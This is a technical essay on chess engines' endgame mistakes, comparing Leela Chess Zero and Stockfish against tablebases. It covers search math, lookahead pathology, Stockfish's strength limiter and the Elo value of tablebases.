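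This comparison is also flawed, because the five-piece endings all follow one pattern and the four-piece ones don't. A proper test would sample from all the endings at each piece count.

### How close this is to Leela at full strength

Even 400 simulations make Leela much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' engine tournament, another Leela network, T82, was rated 2292 when playing by policy alone and 2858 with 400 simulations. A gap of 566 points means the version with search would be expected to score about 96% against the version without it.

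But all the budgets in the 2021 test are very small by tournament standards. At the 60,000 positions a second that DeepMind reports for AlphaZero, 1,600 simulations would take less than three hundredths of a second. According to Leela Chess Zero's own page on the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading tournament for chess programs, a development version of 0.27 ran there in early 2021 on four data-centre graphics cards, with memory set aside for 50 million network evaluations. Haque and colleagues used a single consumer card. The tournament entry also used a different kind of network, called J, which learns from the self-play games of T networks such as those in the test and plays better than they do.

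Leela has since moved to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Its 2024 TCEC entry used one called BT4. In Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), BT4 solved more chess puzzles by policy alone than Ruoss and colleagues' best network did using its value estimates. *Chessformer* (2026) compares a 191-million-parameter transformer with a 195-million-parameter network of the older type that Leela had used in tournaments. Over 2,000 games at three time controls, the transformer made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, equivalent to scoring about 64% against the older version.

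A stronger network probably makes fewer endgame mistakes, but its rating doesn't show how many fewer. The strong network of 2021 was rated 1,345 points above the weak one, and it made 23 times fewer mistakes in one ending and 700 times fewer in another. Puzzle scores don't show the number either, because puzzles mostly test whether a program finds a strong move in a position chosen for having one. No one appears to have published a full tablebase count of the mistakes made by Leela's transformer networks.

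## How does Stockfish compare?

Sadmine and colleagues gave the same endgame positions to Leela 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1, which was released in December 2022. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. Leela's lead depends on the mix of endings in the test, and some of the settings put Stockfish at a disadvantage.

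The test covered four three-piece endings and seven four-piece endings in full, but only a random 1% of the positions in six five-piece endings. Pooling the counts by number of pieces gives these error rates:

| Pieces | Positions tested | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 151,772 | 0.01% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 9,948,236 | 1.48% | 0.88% |
| 5 (1% sample) | 8,275,235 | 1.63% | 1.69% |

Leela's overall lead comes entirely from the four-piece endings. Each five-piece position represents a hundred positions, and if it were weighted that way, Stockfish's overall error rate would be 1.63% and Leela's 1.68%.

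### Where each engine is better

Sadmine and colleagues counted won and drawn positions separately. Among the 14 four-piece groups, Leela did better in 11. Among the 12 five-piece groups, Stockfish did better in nine. These are some of the largest differences:

| Ending | Exact result | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRkr | Win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| KRkp | Win | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| KQkr | Draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
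| KBNkp | Draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| KQkb | Win | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| KQRkp | Win | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| KQRkp | Draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |

The change from four pieces to five probably has more to do with the choice of endings than with the extra piece. In three of the six five-piece endings, White has a queen and another piece against a pawn, and Stockfish did better in all three. It did much worse with bishop and knight against pawn (KBNkp), which accounts for 62% of its five-piece mistakes. Without that ending, Stockfish's five-piece error rate would be 0.78% and Leela's 1.28%.

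Sadmine and colleagues also conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws are easier for Leela. This is true of the pooled error rates. In individual endings, it holds fairly well for Stockfish, which had the lower error rate on wins in nine of the 13 endings where both engines could make mistakes on both wins and draws. But Leela had the lower error rate on draws in only six.

### Mistakes with the last pawn under attack

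In eight of the endings, Black has a king and a pawn against White's king and one or two stronger pieces. A human player who can safely take that pawn usually does, because it leaves Black with a bare king. Sadmine and colleagues therefore checked how often White was attacking the pawn in won positions. In KQRkp, White was attacking it in 87% of the positions where Stockfish erred and 57.5% of those where it moved correctly. They call this a cause for concern.

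It looks less worrying as an error rate. Stockfish made 2,388 mistakes in won KQRkp positions, about 2,079 of them with the pawn under attack. It also played about 534,000 correct moves with the pawn under attack, so its error rate there was 0.39%. The same calculation for the other endings gives:

| Ending | Stockfish, pawn attacked | Stockfish, pawn safe | Leela, pawn attacked | Leela, pawn safe |
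|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkp | 0.40% | 0.50% | 0.51% | 1.03% |
| KQBkp | 0.37% | 0.43% | 0.89% | 1.43% |
| KQNkp | 0.52% | 0.71% | 0.81% | 1.26% |
| KQRkp | 0.39% | 0.08% | 1.01% | 1.32% |
| KRkp | 1.24% | 4.48% | 0.14% | 1.59% |
| KRBkp | 0.54% | 1.18% | 0.60% | 1.78% |
| KRNkp | 0.67% | 1.95% | 0.65% | 2.41% |
| KBNkp | 4.57% | 4.24% | 2.08% | 3.88% |

When the pawn was under attack, Stockfish did about as well in KQRkp as in the other endings with a queen. KQRkp is unusual because Stockfish made almost no mistakes there when the pawn was safe, so most of its few mistakes came when the pawn was under attack.

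The table also weakens another of the study's conclusions, that Leela makes fewer mistakes than Stockfish when the last pawn is under attack. Leela made about 30,200 such mistakes across all eight endings and Stockfish about 34,100, but the difference is due to KRkp and KBNkp. Stockfish made fewer in five of the eight endings.

Stalemate may explain some of Stockfish's mistakes with an attacked pawn. As long as the pawn can move, Black has a legal move. Capturing the pawn can leave Black with none, which turns a win into a draw. A queen and rook control a lot of squares, so this could happen fairly often in KQRkp. Sadmine and colleagues don't list the moves Stockfish chose, but anyone who reran the test could check how many of the mistakes were captures that gave stalemate.

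### What "raw policy" means for an engine without a policy

Sadmine and colleagues describe their main test as a comparison of the two engines' raw policies, but only Leela's network has one. According to Stockfish's documentation, its network only assigns a value to a position. To get a move from it, a program has to try each legal move and compare the values of the resulting positions.

Sadmine and colleagues don't say how they did this. The simplest way is to limit Stockfish to a depth of one ply. In an example in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, a guide to the engine's settings, such a search examines 20 positions from the start of the game, one for each of White's legal moves. The search can also go deeper than one ply, because in the source code of Stockfish (2022) the engine continues past its depth limit with a "quiescence search", which mainly follows captures. This avoids evaluating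 a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. The quiescence search detects checkmate but not stalemate, so Stockfish limited to one ply could easily capture the last pawn and give stalemate.

If this is how the test worked, Stockfish evaluated the position after each possible move, while Leela evaluated only the position before them. That favours Stockfish, but Leela's network is far larger, and each evaluation takes much more computation. A more even test would use Leela's value estimate to evaluate the position after every legal move, then play the move with the best value. Both engines would then look one ply ahead, and the test would compare their value estimates.

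### Did Stockfish choose weaker moves on purpose?

Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, which almost certainly refers to Stockfish's UCI_Elo option. That option had a maximum of 2850, and Stockfish's announcement of version 16 describes it as a way "to reduce its strength". The figure can't be a measure of Stockfish's full strength, because version 15.1 was rated above 4000 on some lists, according to Stockfish's FAQ.

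UCI_Elo has no effect unless the user also turns on UCI_LimitStrength, which is off by default. Sadmine and colleagues don't mention UCI_LimitStrength. If they left it off, Stockfish was not limited to 2850 and played the best moves it could find; otherwise, it sometimes played weaker moves by design.

The 2022 source code shows how the limiter works. It first converts the rating *R* to a skill level *L*, with a maximum of 20:

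$$L = \left(\frac{R-1346.6}{143.4}\right)^{1/0.806}$$

A rating of 2850 gives a level of about 18.5. The handicap applies at any level below 20, so it would have been active.

The engine then finds its four best moves and adds a bonus to each one's score. Part of the bonus makes up for some of a weaker move's disadvantage, and part is random. At level 18.5, this amounts to playing the move *i* with the highest value of

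$$-0.35\,g_i + \frac{r_i}{128}\,\Delta$$

Here $g_i$ is how far the move's score is below the best score, and $r_i$ is a random whole number from 0 to 82, drawn separately for each move. Δ is the gap between the best and fourth-best scores, capped at the value of one pawn.

For example, suppose the third and fourth moves are too far behind to matter. The engine then plays the second-best move about 27% of the time if it is half a pawn behind the best, about 11% of the time if it is a full pawn behind, and never if it is more than about 1.8 pawns behind. The limiter would therefore cause mistakes where a winning move and a drawing move have similar scores, but it wouldn't make Stockfish give away a queen if the search finds the loss.

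The limiter also makes the search itself less efficient, because the engine has to score four moves instead of concentrating on the best one. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's measurements, reports that searching four moves weakened version 15.1 by about 199 Elo points in games with a minute per player and a little extra time per move.

If the limiter was on, the published rates overstate how often Stockfish errs at full strength, but the counts don't show by how much. The limiter's random numbers also differ from run to run, so repeating the test would give slightly different counts. If Sadmine and colleagues got their "raw policy" moves by calling Stockfish's network directly, the limiter could have affected only the test with search.

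Even with the limiter on, the engines wouldn't have played at 2850 in this test. The rating scale is based on games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move, according to a developer's note from July 2019 reproduced on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). Without that much search, Stockfish is far weaker. In the project's matches between Stockfish at each depth and Stockfish at one ply less, the differences from depth 1 to depth 18 add up to roughly 1,950 Elo points.

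The origin of Leela's 2850 rating is also unclear. If it comes from games between versions of Leela, it may not be equivalent to 2850 on Stockfish's scale.

### Why 400 positions is not equal effort

The test with search covered four groups: drawn KQkr, won KRkr, won KRkp, and drawn KRkp. Searching up to 400 positions removed a large share of both engines' mistakes and narrowed the gap between them, but Leela still made fewer mistakes in all four groups.

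Leela had already been ahead in all four without search. Sadmine and colleagues didn't run a search on any of the groups where Stockfish had done better, such as won KQkb or the five-piece endings with a queen. So the test can't show which engine makes fewer mistakes overall with 400 positions.

Giving both engines the same number of positions also puts Stockfish at a disadvantage, because it relies on examining many positions quickly. For their consistency checks, Fluri and colleagues let the same version of Leela examine 400 positions a move, then varied the number for the same version of Stockfish until the two scored about equally in matches of at least 1,000 games. Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions a move, roughly 200 times as many as Leela. With its older hand-written evaluation in place of the neural network, it needed about 4.1 million.

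In the Stockfish project's own measurements, version 15.1 completed a five-ply search from the starting position after 174 positions and a six-ply search after 1,303. It would therefore complete five plies with 400 positions, compared with 13 plies with 81,000. In the project's matches between depths, the differences from depth 5 to depth 13 add up to about 1,130 Elo points. These figures are only a rough guide to the tablebase test, because a four-piece ending usually offers fewer moves than a full board, so Stockfish can search deeper with the same budget. The ratio of 200 also comes from whole games and may be different in simple endings.

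A fairer comparison could give both engines the same thinking time on typical hardware, or use budgets at which they play equally well, as Fluri and colleagues did. With a budget of 400 positions each, Leela would probably make fewer mistakes even if Stockfish were just as accurate at equal strength.

### What the centipawn comparison can show

The average centipawn losses, −408 for Leela's mistakes and 282 for Stockfish's, have problems besides their large spread. Sadmine and colleagues treat the figure further from zero as a sign that the engine better recognises how bad its move was. But centipawn loss usually means the best move's score minus the chosen move's, which can't be negative if both scores come from the same search. Sadmine and colleagues don't explain why the two averages have opposite signs, or which engine's scores went into each.

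The two engines also score positions in different units. Since version 15.1, a Stockfish score of 100 centipawns has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, regardless of which pieces are on the board. Leela converts its value estimates into scores differently. Fluri and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores to Leela's scale of expected results, but they still warn that differences in the two engines' evaluations can't be compared directly.

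The averages might show that an engine's scores tend to separate its wrong moves from the right ones. One could find out which engine evaluates endings more accurately by comparing each engine's estimated chances of a win, draw and loss, instead of its centipawn scores, with the exact result in all the positions, not only the misplayed ones.

### Later tests

In a 2024 talk, Haque and colleagues list the 2023 comparison as their most recent work on chess, followed by a thesis on the Go program KataGo. The Stockfish project has continued to test how much tablebases help its engine, but it measures game results rather than individual mistakes. The 2023 error rates describe an engine four major versions behind Stockfish 19, possibly with its handicap on. Repeating the test with a current version, the handicap off and a search of closer to 81,000 positions would show how much of Leela's lead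 in the four-piece endings was real.

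## Why do the mistakes happen, and how can more search make a move worse?

Leela's mistakes start in its neural network, whose policy and value are both estimates. Search corrects most of them, because positions a few moves later are usually easier to evaluate. But search evaluates those later positions with the same network and averages the results. If the network overrates the positions after a drawing move, or underrates those after a winning one, extra simulations can replace a correct move with a wrong one. Haque and colleagues followed this process simulation by simulation in several endings.

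### How the search divides its simulations

In each simulation, the search has to choose which move to follow from every position it passes through. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, it takes the move with the largest value of

$$Q + U, \qquad U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

- *Q* is the average value of the positions examined after this move so far, from −1 (a loss for the player choosing) to +1 (a win).
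- *P* is the network's policy for this move.
- *N* is the number of simulations that have followed this move.
- *N*<sub>total</sub> is the number that have passed through the position before it.
- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* gives a current default of 1.75, which rises slowly as simulations accumulate. The default may have been different in the version tested in 2021.

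At the start of a search, the policy mostly determines which moves are tried. A move with no simulations has *N* = 0, so its bonus *U* is $cP\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}$, and a move with a policy of 0.30 gets ten times the bonus of one with 0.03. An untried move also has no average to use as its *Q*, so AlphaZero gave it 0, the value of a draw. Leela uses the average of the position before the move, minus an amount that grows as the search tries more of the likelier moves. The search can therefore take a long time to try a good move with a very low policy.

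As simulations accumulate, *U* shrinks and the choice of move depends mainly on *Q*. For a move that receives nearly all the simulations, *U* is about $cP/\sqrt{N}$. With *P* = 0.30 and *c* = 1.75, that is 0.05 after 100 simulations and 0.013 after 1,600. By then, a small difference between two moves' average values outweighs the policy.

The rule also explains why a search can take so long to change its choice. The rule keeps *Q* + *U* roughly level across moves, so a move with a lower average gets fewer simulations. Suppose two moves have policies of 0.32 and 0.28, and the first move's average stays 0.05 higher. With *c* = 1.75, the second move gets about 290 of the first 1,600 simulations and about 680 of the first 6,400. If the second move is the right one, quadrupling the search little more than doubles the evidence for it.

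Averaging adds to the delay. Suppose a move has had 1,000 simulations with an average of 0.10, and the search then finds a clear win. Even if every further simulation returns 0.99, it takes about 127 of them to raise the average to 0.20. Stockfish's alpha-beta search avoids this delay because it scores a position by the best line it has found instead of an average.

### Why the policy and the value can disagree

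Both numbers come from the same network, but AlphaZero's training method, which Leela adopted, gives them different targets. For each position from a self-play game, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_m \pi_m \log p_m \;+\; \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here *v* is the network's value and *z* is the result of the game. For each move *m*, $p_m$ is the policy and $\pi_m$ is the share of search simulations that went to that move. The last term penalizes large weights.

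The policy learns to predict what a search would choose, and the value learns to predict how the game will end, so neither is trained on the exact result. If the program often fails to win a won position against itself, the correct prediction of *z* is well below 1. In the examples below, the network gives values of 0.11, 0.27 and 0.35 to positions that are certain wins with perfect play. Values that low make a difficult win hard to distinguish from a draw.

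### Four positions, move by move

The table gives positions in FEN, a standard text code that many chess programs and tablebase websites accept. FEN lists the board row by row from the top, with digits counting empty squares, and ends with the side to move. Qg1 means the queen moves to g1, and a move without a capital letter, such as d4, is a pawn move. The policy and searches come from the strong 2021 network, and the exact results come from tablebases.

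| Position | Exact results | Policy's choice | Choice with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| `8/K7/2k5/8/8/3Q4/8/7q b` | Qg1 wins, Qa1 draws | Qa1 | Qg1 after a few simulations |
| `8/2P5/8/k7/1rK5/8/8/8 w` | Kd3 and Kd5 win, Kc3 draws | Kc3 | Kc3 until about 12,000 simulations, then a winning move |
| `8/6p1/8/8/8/K7/3P4/1k6 w` | d4 wins, Kb3 draws | d4 | Kb3 at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations, d4 from about 2,700 |
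| `k7/4R3/8/3K1q2/8/8/8/6Q1 w` | Re5 and Kd4 win, Kc4, Kc6 and Kd6 draw | Re5 | Re5 up to 36 simulations, a drawing move from 37 to 80,187, then Kd4 |

Each side has a king and a queen, and Black can give check with Qg1 or Qa1. After Qa1, White can block with the queen on a6, which also checks Black's king. Black has to take White's queen or lose its own. White's king then recaptures, leaving only the two kings, which is a draw. After Qg1, White can't escape this way because its king is too far away to recapture if the queen blocks.

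The policy slightly prefers the wrong move, Qa1, to the correct one, Qg1, by 0.1065 to 0.0974. But the network values the position after Qg1 at 0.3477 and the position after Qa1 at only 0.0067. Once each move has had one simulation, the difference in policy contributes about 0.01 to the selection rule (with *c* = 1.75), while the difference in value contributes 0.34. Mistakes of this kind, where the policy prefers the wrong move but the values favor the right one, are the most common in the study and the easiest for search to correct.

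Haque and colleagues give this position a decision depth of 5. That is too low if depth is measured in plies, because White can answer Qg1 with Ka8, and Black then has no mate in two. A depth of 5 would fit a mate in five moves, or nine plies.

White has a pawn on c7, one step from promotion, and Black's rook on b4 is checking the king on c4. The natural-looking Kc3 lets Black draw by moving the rook to b6. If White then promotes to a queen, the rook gives check on c6, and White must either take it, which is stalemate, or lose the queen. Promoting to a rook avoids the stalemate but leaves a drawn ending with a rook on each side. Kd3 and Kd5 move the king off the c-file, and White can then win, although it takes up to 59 plies.

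Here the policy and the value are both wrong. The policy is 0.3229 for Kc3, 0.2838 for Kd3 and 0.2776 for Kd5, and the values after these moves are 0.9144, 0.8501 and 0.3855. Kc3 has the highest average value for about 6,000 simulations, until Kd3 overtakes it. But Leela plays the move with the most simulations, and Kc3 has many more by then, so the choice changes only at about 12,000.

The drawing line is only five plies long, and a search that examined every line to six plies would find the stalemate. Haque and colleagues don't show which lines Leela searched after Kc3, so it's unclear whether it neglected the rook's move to b6 or the sacrifice that follows.

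In this race between two pawns, White can start with d4 or Kb3. After d4, White promotes first, Black promotes immediately afterwards, and White then wins Black's new queen with a series of queen checks. After Kb3, Black promotes first and the game is a draw.

The policy is slightly higher for d4 than for Kb3 (0.3563 to 0.348), but the value is higher for Kb3 (0.1457 to 0.1053). After one simulation of each move, the policy lead adds about 0.01 to the search score of d4 and the value lead adds about 0.04 to that of Kb3, so Kb3 is already ahead. The network keeps scoring the positions after d4 as close to a draw until the search goes much deeper. On the main line, the value first exceeds 0.99 at the 15th ply, when White gives the check that wins the queen.

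At around 1,500 simulations, the selection rule starts to favour d4 consistently, because *U* grows for a move that the search has rarely tried. At about 2,200, the search reaches the winning checks and the average for d4 jumps. By 2,700, d4 has the most simulations. In the tablebase test, this position counts as a mistake at all three search budgets, but it wouldn't have at 3,000 simulations.

Leela needs less search to find the winning move in a similar position with two queens (`q7/k7/8/2K5/8/8/8/6Q1 w`). The policy rates the winning Kb5 above the drawing Kd6, by 0.0728 to 0.0702, but the value rates Kd6 higher, by 0.2834 to 0.2707. Leela chooses Kd6 with 400 simulations but switches to Kb5 with 800, because the network evaluates later positions more accurately than the ones immediately after the two moves.

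**Re5 or a king move**

In this KQRkq position, White is in check from Black's queen and has five legal moves, two of which win. Re5 is one of the winning moves. The policy ranks it first, and the network also gives the resulting position the highest value. Leela would have moved correctly if it had used the policy alone or searched only one ply ahead.

After 36 simulations, the drawing move Kd6 takes the highest average. Another drawing move, Kc6, passes both winning moves after about 1,400 simulations and has the most simulations from 3,753 to 80,187. Leela then switches to Kd4, not back to its original choice of Re5. The misleading estimates must lie deeper in the tree, since the values one ply ahead pointed to a winning move. (Haque and colleagues date the change of move from the change in the averages. The most-visited move may have changed slightly later.)

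### How often search spoils a correct move

Haque and colleagues list every position in the test where the policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. The six four-piece endings have 19 such positions, 17 in KPkp and 2 in KPkr. The KQRkq sample has 27.

| | Four-piece endings | KQRkq sample |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 20.6 million | 830,716 |
| Policy right, all three searches wrong | 19 | 27 |
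| As a rate | about 1 in 1.1 million | about 1 in 31,000 |
| All mistakes at 1,600 simulations | 89 | about 230 |
| Share where the policy alone was right | at least 21% | at least 12% |

The shares are minimums because the list leaves out positions where a smaller search was right and the search with 1,600 simulations was wrong.

Search still corrects far more mistakes than it causes. In the four-piece endings, searching with 1,600 simulations corrected more than 47,500 of the policy's mistakes and spoiled between 19 and 89 correct moves. But because search removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes, the ones it causes make up a noticeable share of those that remain.

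Some of these cases may also be due more to chance than to a bad search. The policy rated d4 above Kb3 by less than one percentage point, and Kb5 above Kd6 by about a quarter of a percentage point. Across 20 million positions, a policy that rates two moves almost equally will sometimes put the right one first by chance. Checking the size of the policy's lead in all 46 listed positions could separate the two explanations.

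### Which positions the network gets wrong

Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by decision depth and calculated an error rate for each group. Without search, the strong network did worst at depths with few positions, even when the depth was shallow. The pattern appeared in all six four-piece endings and in KQRkq.

Haque and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the network being trained less on rare kinds of position. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often each kind came up in training. The number of positions at a given depth comes from the list of all legal positions, which can have a very different mix from the self-play games used in training. They leave counting the training positions to future work.

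The list could be a poor guide to how often won positions appear in training. A winning player who keeps shortening the distance to mate passes through every smaller distance. Unless the games stop early, positions close to mate should therefore be common in training, even if few are on the list. The mistakes in these positions would then need an explanation other than rarity.

Small groups also give unreliable rates. At a depth with 50 positions, one mistake gives an error rate of 2%, eight times the strong network's overall rate in KQkr. Other depths with 50 positions will show no mistakes. Chance produces most of the extreme values on a graph, though it doesn't raise the average rate across small groups. The share of legal moves that are mistakes may also differ from depth to depth, and the study didn't adjust for it.

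When Leela searched with 400 simulations, its remaining mistakes in KQkr were all at greater depths and no longer had any clear relationship to the number of positions. This makes sense because when a losing move leads to mate within a few plies, the search can reach the mate, whose value is exact. It then matters little whether the network has seen similar positions.

In some endings, a small search still makes mistakes at decision depths below 35, although Haque and colleagues say in a later talk that it removes them all. The thesis reports mistakes at shallow depths in KPkq and KQkq with 400 simulations, and two of the positions above are also counterexamples. The choice between Kb5 and Kd6 has a decision depth of 23, and the choice between d4 and Kb3 has a depth of 33.

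Great depth doesn't guarantee a mistake either. In the KQRkq position with the longest forced mate (`Q7/2k5/8/8/8/8/RK1q4/8 w`), White needs 131 plies to win. White is in check and has four moves, of which two win, one draws, and one allows mate on the next move. The policy, the value and the search all favour Kb3, one of the winning moves, from the start. Leela only has to prefer a winning first move here, without seeing the mate 131 plies later. In KQRkq as a whole, error rates with search tended to rise with depth, but Haque and colleagues found no simple relationship.

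### Search pathology

Researchers have known since around 1980 that looking further ahead can produce worse decisions. They call this lookahead pathology, which the computer scientist Dana Nau described in 1983 as occurring when deeper search consistently degrades the decision. The early examples were artificial games searched by minimax, the method that alpha-beta search speeds up.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program judges every position as either won or lost and is wrong 5% of the time, with each error independent of the others. Take a lost position with ten legal moves. Every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and the program has to judge all ten correctly to see that its own position is lost. The chance that it misjudges at least one is

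$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Judging the position directly would have given an error rate of 5%. Looking one ply ahead lowers that to about 3% when exactly one of the ten moves wins. But in lost positions it raises the error rate by much more, and the increase grows with the number of legal moves.

Chess mostly avoids this because its errors aren't independent. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead after the next move, so neighbouring positions tend to have the same result and similar evaluations. In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) built this kind of chess-like dependence into a model game, and the pathology disappeared. The pathology was more likely with many legal moves or with an evaluation that could take only a few values.

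In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues tested two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle, and found that deeper search sometimes did worse in all three games. Endgames are a natural place to look for this effect because a single king move can turn a win into a draw while leaving the same pieces on the board.

Monte Carlo tree search has a further weakness because it averages. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. In the harshest version, a player who is winning always has exactly one move that keeps the win. With ten legal moves per position, these are the shares of later positions that are wins for the original player:

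| Plies after the player's move | After the winning move | After a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 91% | 90.9% |

After a losing move, the opponent has one reply that keeps the advantage and nine that give it back, so 90% of the positions one ply later are wins again. Each further ply cuts the difference between the two columns to a tenth. A search that spreads its simulations evenly and averages the results therefore gets worse at distinguishing the moves as it goes deeper, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

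Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens in the harshest version of the game if the exploration constant *c* is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$, where *N* is the number of simulations. For 1,600 simulations, this minimum is about 17,000, so the theorem doesn't cover a program with a constant near 2. But they also ran the search on 500 games for each combination of settings, using 10 to 100,000 simulations, and found the effect at much lower values of *c*. In the harshest version, more search eventually reduced accuracy under every setting they tried. The effect almost vanished when each alternative to the right move had only a 50% chance of being a mistake.

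One estimate is that in about 40 to 50% of sampled chess positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move are mistakes. This probably overstates how unforgiving chess is, because the method used a deep Stockfish search in place of the exact result, ignored draws and counted a mistake whenever the evaluation changed sign. A drop from slightly better to slightly worse would count as a mistake, even if both positions are draws.

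Leela is also less exposed to this problem than the programs in their experiments, which used Monte Carlo tree search without a policy. A good policy directs most simulations to sensible replies, so the average after a losing move includes fewer lines in which the opponent immediately throws away the win. In KQRkq, however, a drawing move may need several precise replies from the defender. If the policy rates those replies low, the search will spend many simulations on lines where the defender makes a mistake, and the average for the drawing move will be too high. This could explain the long preference for Kc6, but confirming it would require the policies and values deeper in that search tree.

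Haque and colleagues call the KQRkq example "local pathology". Larger searches still made fewer mistakes overall, and in the positions the researchers followed further, Leela eventually reached a winning move. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search always identifies the best move if given unlimited time. They also cite a worst case in which the time required grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. An unchanged choice of move is therefore weak evidence that more search won't correct it. Leela preferred the same drawing move from 3,753 to 80,187 simulations, a more than twentyfold increase.

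## Do these mistakes cost games?

Stockfish's endgame mistakes now have very little effect on its results in matches between engines. In a 2025 test, version 17.1 gained only about 1.3 Elo points from using tablebases for all positions with up to six pieces, too little to distinguish from zero. Versions from before Stockfish adopted a neural network gained more than ten times as much, and Leela gained even more in 2018.

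These figures come from thousands of games between an engine and an otherwise identical copy that has tablebases. Once the position is in the tables, that copy keeps every win and every draw, so its extra points show how much access to exact results helps.

By the Elo formula, an engine rated 10 points above its opponent is expected to score about 51.4 from 100 games instead of 50, or one extra half-point in about 35 games.

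### Stockfish with and without tables

The Stockfish project has run this experiment on many versions of its engine, with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds a move. The last two columns convert its results:

| Version | Gain from six-piece tables (Elo) | Expected score with tables | Games per extra half-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14.5 ± 1.4 | 52.1% | 24 |
| 7 | 15.6 ± 1.3 | 52.2% | 22 |
| 8 | 15.8 ± 1.3 | 52.3% | 22 |
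| 9 | 16.5 ± 1.5 | 52.4% | 21 |
| 10 | 16.2 ± 1.5 | 52.3% | 21 |
| 11 | 15.8 ± 1.5 | 52.3% | 22 |
| 12 | 7.2 ± 1.4 | 51.0% | 48 |
| 13 | 11.1 ± 1.4 | 51.6% | 31 |
| 14 | 7.3 ± 1.4 | 51.1% | 48 |
| 15 | 2.7 ± 1.4 | 50.4% | 129 |
| 17.1 | 1.26 ± 1.46 | 50.2% | 276 |

The gain halved with version 12, the first to use a neural network. It rose again in version 13, for no obvious reason, then fell to almost nothing.

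Stronger engines draw more often, which can shrink any rating difference, but that explains little of this decline. The project also measured how a 20% difference in thinking time affected each version's rating, and that effect fell only from about 35 Elo in version 6 to 29 in version 17.1.

The version 17.1 match lasted 50,000 games. The copy with tables won 13,853, lost 13,671 and drew the rest, a surplus of 182 wins. Given the margin of error, the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 2.7 Elo.

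Seven-piece tables may not add much strength. In *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, Uski cites a match of 38,184 games from September 2025, played with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds a move. The tables added 1.77 ± 1.53 Elo. Another contributor to the discussion says the match used six-piece tables. Uski denies this and says the tables took up 8.5 TB in memory, far more than the six-piece set needs.

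The project doesn't appear to have published a tablebase match for version 19 or for version 18, which VandeVondele (2026) announced in January in *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*.

An older test, on a development version from 2018–2020, also varied the number of pieces in the tables. Each of the four entrants played more than 82,000 games at the faster time control. Six-piece tables added 20 Elo and five-piece tables added 9, but four-piece tables made no measurable difference.

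With 60 seconds plus 0.6, the same engine gained only 10.55 ± 2.25 Elo from six-piece tables. In Uski's *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test* (2020), a forum discussion of these results, the engine tester Kai Laskos calls the smaller gain curious. Laskos had expected stronger play to settle more games in the endgame, and doubts that the higher draw rate (71% instead of 59%) is the whole explanation. It does seem to be a large part of it, since the copy with six-piece tables won roughly 57% of the decisive games at the faster time control and 55% at the slower one.

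### What else affects the result

Looking up a position takes time that the engine could spend searching. The project's rule of thumb is that 1% of speed is worth about 2.1 Elo at the faster time control. If lookups slowed version 17.1 by 1%, the tables' real benefit was about 3.4 Elo rather than 1.3.

A contributor to Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test* (2025) suspects that tablebase lookups now slow the engine very little, partly because the neural network takes longer to evaluate a position than the old hand-written evaluation did. Lookups therefore use a smaller share of the engine's time. That should have made tables more valuable from version 12 on, but the gain from using them fell. A match that gave both copies of the engine the same number of positions per move, instead of the same time, would remove the effect of the slowdown.

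Tablebases also help before the endgame begins, because Stockfish can look up during its search which exchanges lead to a win and which to a draw. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from entering better endings, and only the rest from avoiding mistakes within them.

The project starts these games from positions in which one side already has an advantage of about a pawn, and the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed. Jörg Oster, another contributor to the 2025 discussion, wonders whether such openings decide most games too early for tables to matter. But 45% of the games in the version 17.1 match were draws, and in 24% of the pairs both games were drawn. The openings also can't explain the decline, because versions 6 to 11 gained about 15 Elo from tables in games with the same kind of opening.

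Rules that stop games early can hide mistakes. Under the settings in *Running Fastchess*, a guide to Stockfish's match software, an engine loses once it has rated its own position at −600 centipawns or worse for three moves in a row. An engine with tablebases rates its position near −20,000 centipawns as soon as it finds a forced line into a lost tablebase position. The game then ends, and an opponent without tablebases gets the full point without having to show that it can win.

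The project played its matches for versions 6 to 15 without such rules, but doesn't state whether it did the same for version 17.1. *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain?* (Infuehr, 2021) discusses an earlier match that used them, with a limit of −400 centipawns. The copy with tables scored 1.3 ± 3.7 Elo worse over 4,000 games, 88% of which were draws. With so many draws and the early stopping rule, that match was unlikely to detect a small benefit.

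The TCEC tournament goes further and uses six-piece tables to award results. *The 20th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC20* describes a game that this rule ended just as the engine Defenchess was about to demonstrate a 55-move mate with rook and pawn against bishop and pawn. An engine unable to win that position would have received the same point.

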